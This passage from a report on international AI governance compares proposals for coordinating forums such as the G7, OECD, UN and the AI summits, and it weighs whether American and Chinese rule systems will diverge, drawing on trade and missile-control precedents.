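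Better institutional design may not solve the problem. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of a later book by Maas, argues that institutions cannot be separated from power. Governments control markets and chips, a few companies decide what to build and when to release it, and neither may want to use its power for a common purpose. Chesterman, who was the principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body, adds that major changes to international institutions have usually followed a crisis.

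This explains the lack of a hard limit better than the number of forums does. Design still matters, though, because if a disaster changed governments' minds, they would probably use whatever draft texts and trained staff were available, and those take time to prepare.

### Ways to divide the work

Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, prefer expanding the existing network of forums. They compare it to the internet, which reroutes traffic when one connection fails. The G7 starts projects, the OECD develops them and larger groups spread them. Safety institutes study risks, and standards bodies turn principles into specifications. The UN gathers scientific evidence and draws attention to poorer countries' needs, while development banks and others provide most of the money.

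The plan describes fairly well how the OECD's AI Principles spread. But it depends on the G7 being willing to act first, and in 2026 the G7 could not even agree on a group to share information about frontier risks. A network also has no one responsible for noticing when a task is left undone. The proposal came from a forum for officials from seven rich governments, not including China, which may explain why it begins with the G7.

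Tanner, Belle and colleagues discuss a way to keep such a network coherent. Some texts would act as "anchors" that others build on, and "hooks" would connect new rules to them. A company that followed the G7 code could then save work by seeing which requirements of another framework it had already met. Participants warned that the method fails if too many texts become anchors.

*Global AI governance* (2024), by Huw Roberts and three co-authors, also opposes a new central body. It argues that competition between states makes one unlikely, and that existing institutions have problems of their own. It proposes strengthening those institutions and coordinating them better. For example, the OECD would continue its policy work and the standards bodies their technical work, but with more resources and closer links.

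This requires less of governments than a new treaty would, but someone still has to pay for the staff, and members can leave. UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 with support from almost every country, but in July 2025 the United States announced its withdrawal from the organisation.

Organisers of the international AI summits currently improvise the secretariat. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Oxford Martin School, proposes a lasting one to carry work from one summit to the next. It also proposes that hosts coordinate their agendas, that technical meetings take place alongside the summits, and that participation run on two tracks so that wider public involvement does not crowd out work on frontier AI.

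A secretariat could have reminded ministers in Paris that they had promised risk thresholds in Seoul, though it could not have made them agree on any. The hardest decision would be who joins the work on frontier AI. Without China, the summits would lose one of their advantages over the G7. Most developing countries, if excluded, might see the other track as a lesser substitute.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes bringing today's scattered initiatives together in a single framework with annexes, including a common approach to evaluating frontier models. But governments would first have to negotiate the framework, and the United States would probably refuse.

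### Will two rule systems harden?

American and Chinese projects may split the network. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) argued during the Évian summit that two systems were forming, and contrasted the "trusted partners" talks with China's open invitation to join its new organisation.

Guey and colleagues tried to measure the divide by scoring 15 institutions and texts on how much each emphasised five themes. They added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted those for rights and safety. China's proposed organisation scored +2, the G7's Hiroshima Process −1.5 and the UN's Dialogue and panel 0.

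The method exaggerates the contrast. A body that gave full weight to all five themes would score +1, so zero is not a neutral point. Subtracting safety from sovereignty also treats them as opposites, although China's plan lists safety and controllability among its principles. The paper predates the signing of the organisation's founding agreement and relies on its founders' stated aims.

The two groups have different priorities, but they have not yet produced rules that a company or country could not follow at the same time. The Chinese-led organisation has not published any rules for frontier models, and some countries belong to both sides' projects. Still, Tanner and colleagues report that several experts feared that the organisation and Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, would together encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two camps.

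One reply is that clubs often add members. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began with 23 members in 1947, and its successor, the WTO, has more than 160, including China. The Global Partnership on AI grew from 15 members to 44 when it combined with the OECD's programme.

The trade example is less comforting than it first appears. China applied to rejoin the GATT in 1986 but did not become a member of its successor, the WTO, until 2001, and a 15-year delay would be far too long for frontier AI. A rival Soviet-led trading bloc also lasted from 1949 to 1991. But the division was never complete, because Czechoslovakia, Poland, Romania and Hungary belonged to both systems for part of that time. Countries such as Indonesia and Kazakhstan could similarly belong to competing systems of AI rules.

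A closer precedent is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries founded in 1987 to limit exports of missiles and their parts. It has grown to 35 members, but China, which applied in 2004, is still not one of them. A group can add many members and still lack the country that matters most to its purpose, because existing members must be willing to admit a newcomer and the newcomer must accept rules it did not write.

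The first real split over AI may come in technical standards for agents, where some of the experts thought countries might diverge. If American and Chinese agents identified themselves in incompatible ways, a hospital in Jakarta would have to support both or choose one. Companies from both countries already work in the ITU and ISO, so they could still agree on a common method before either country's becomes too expensive to replace.
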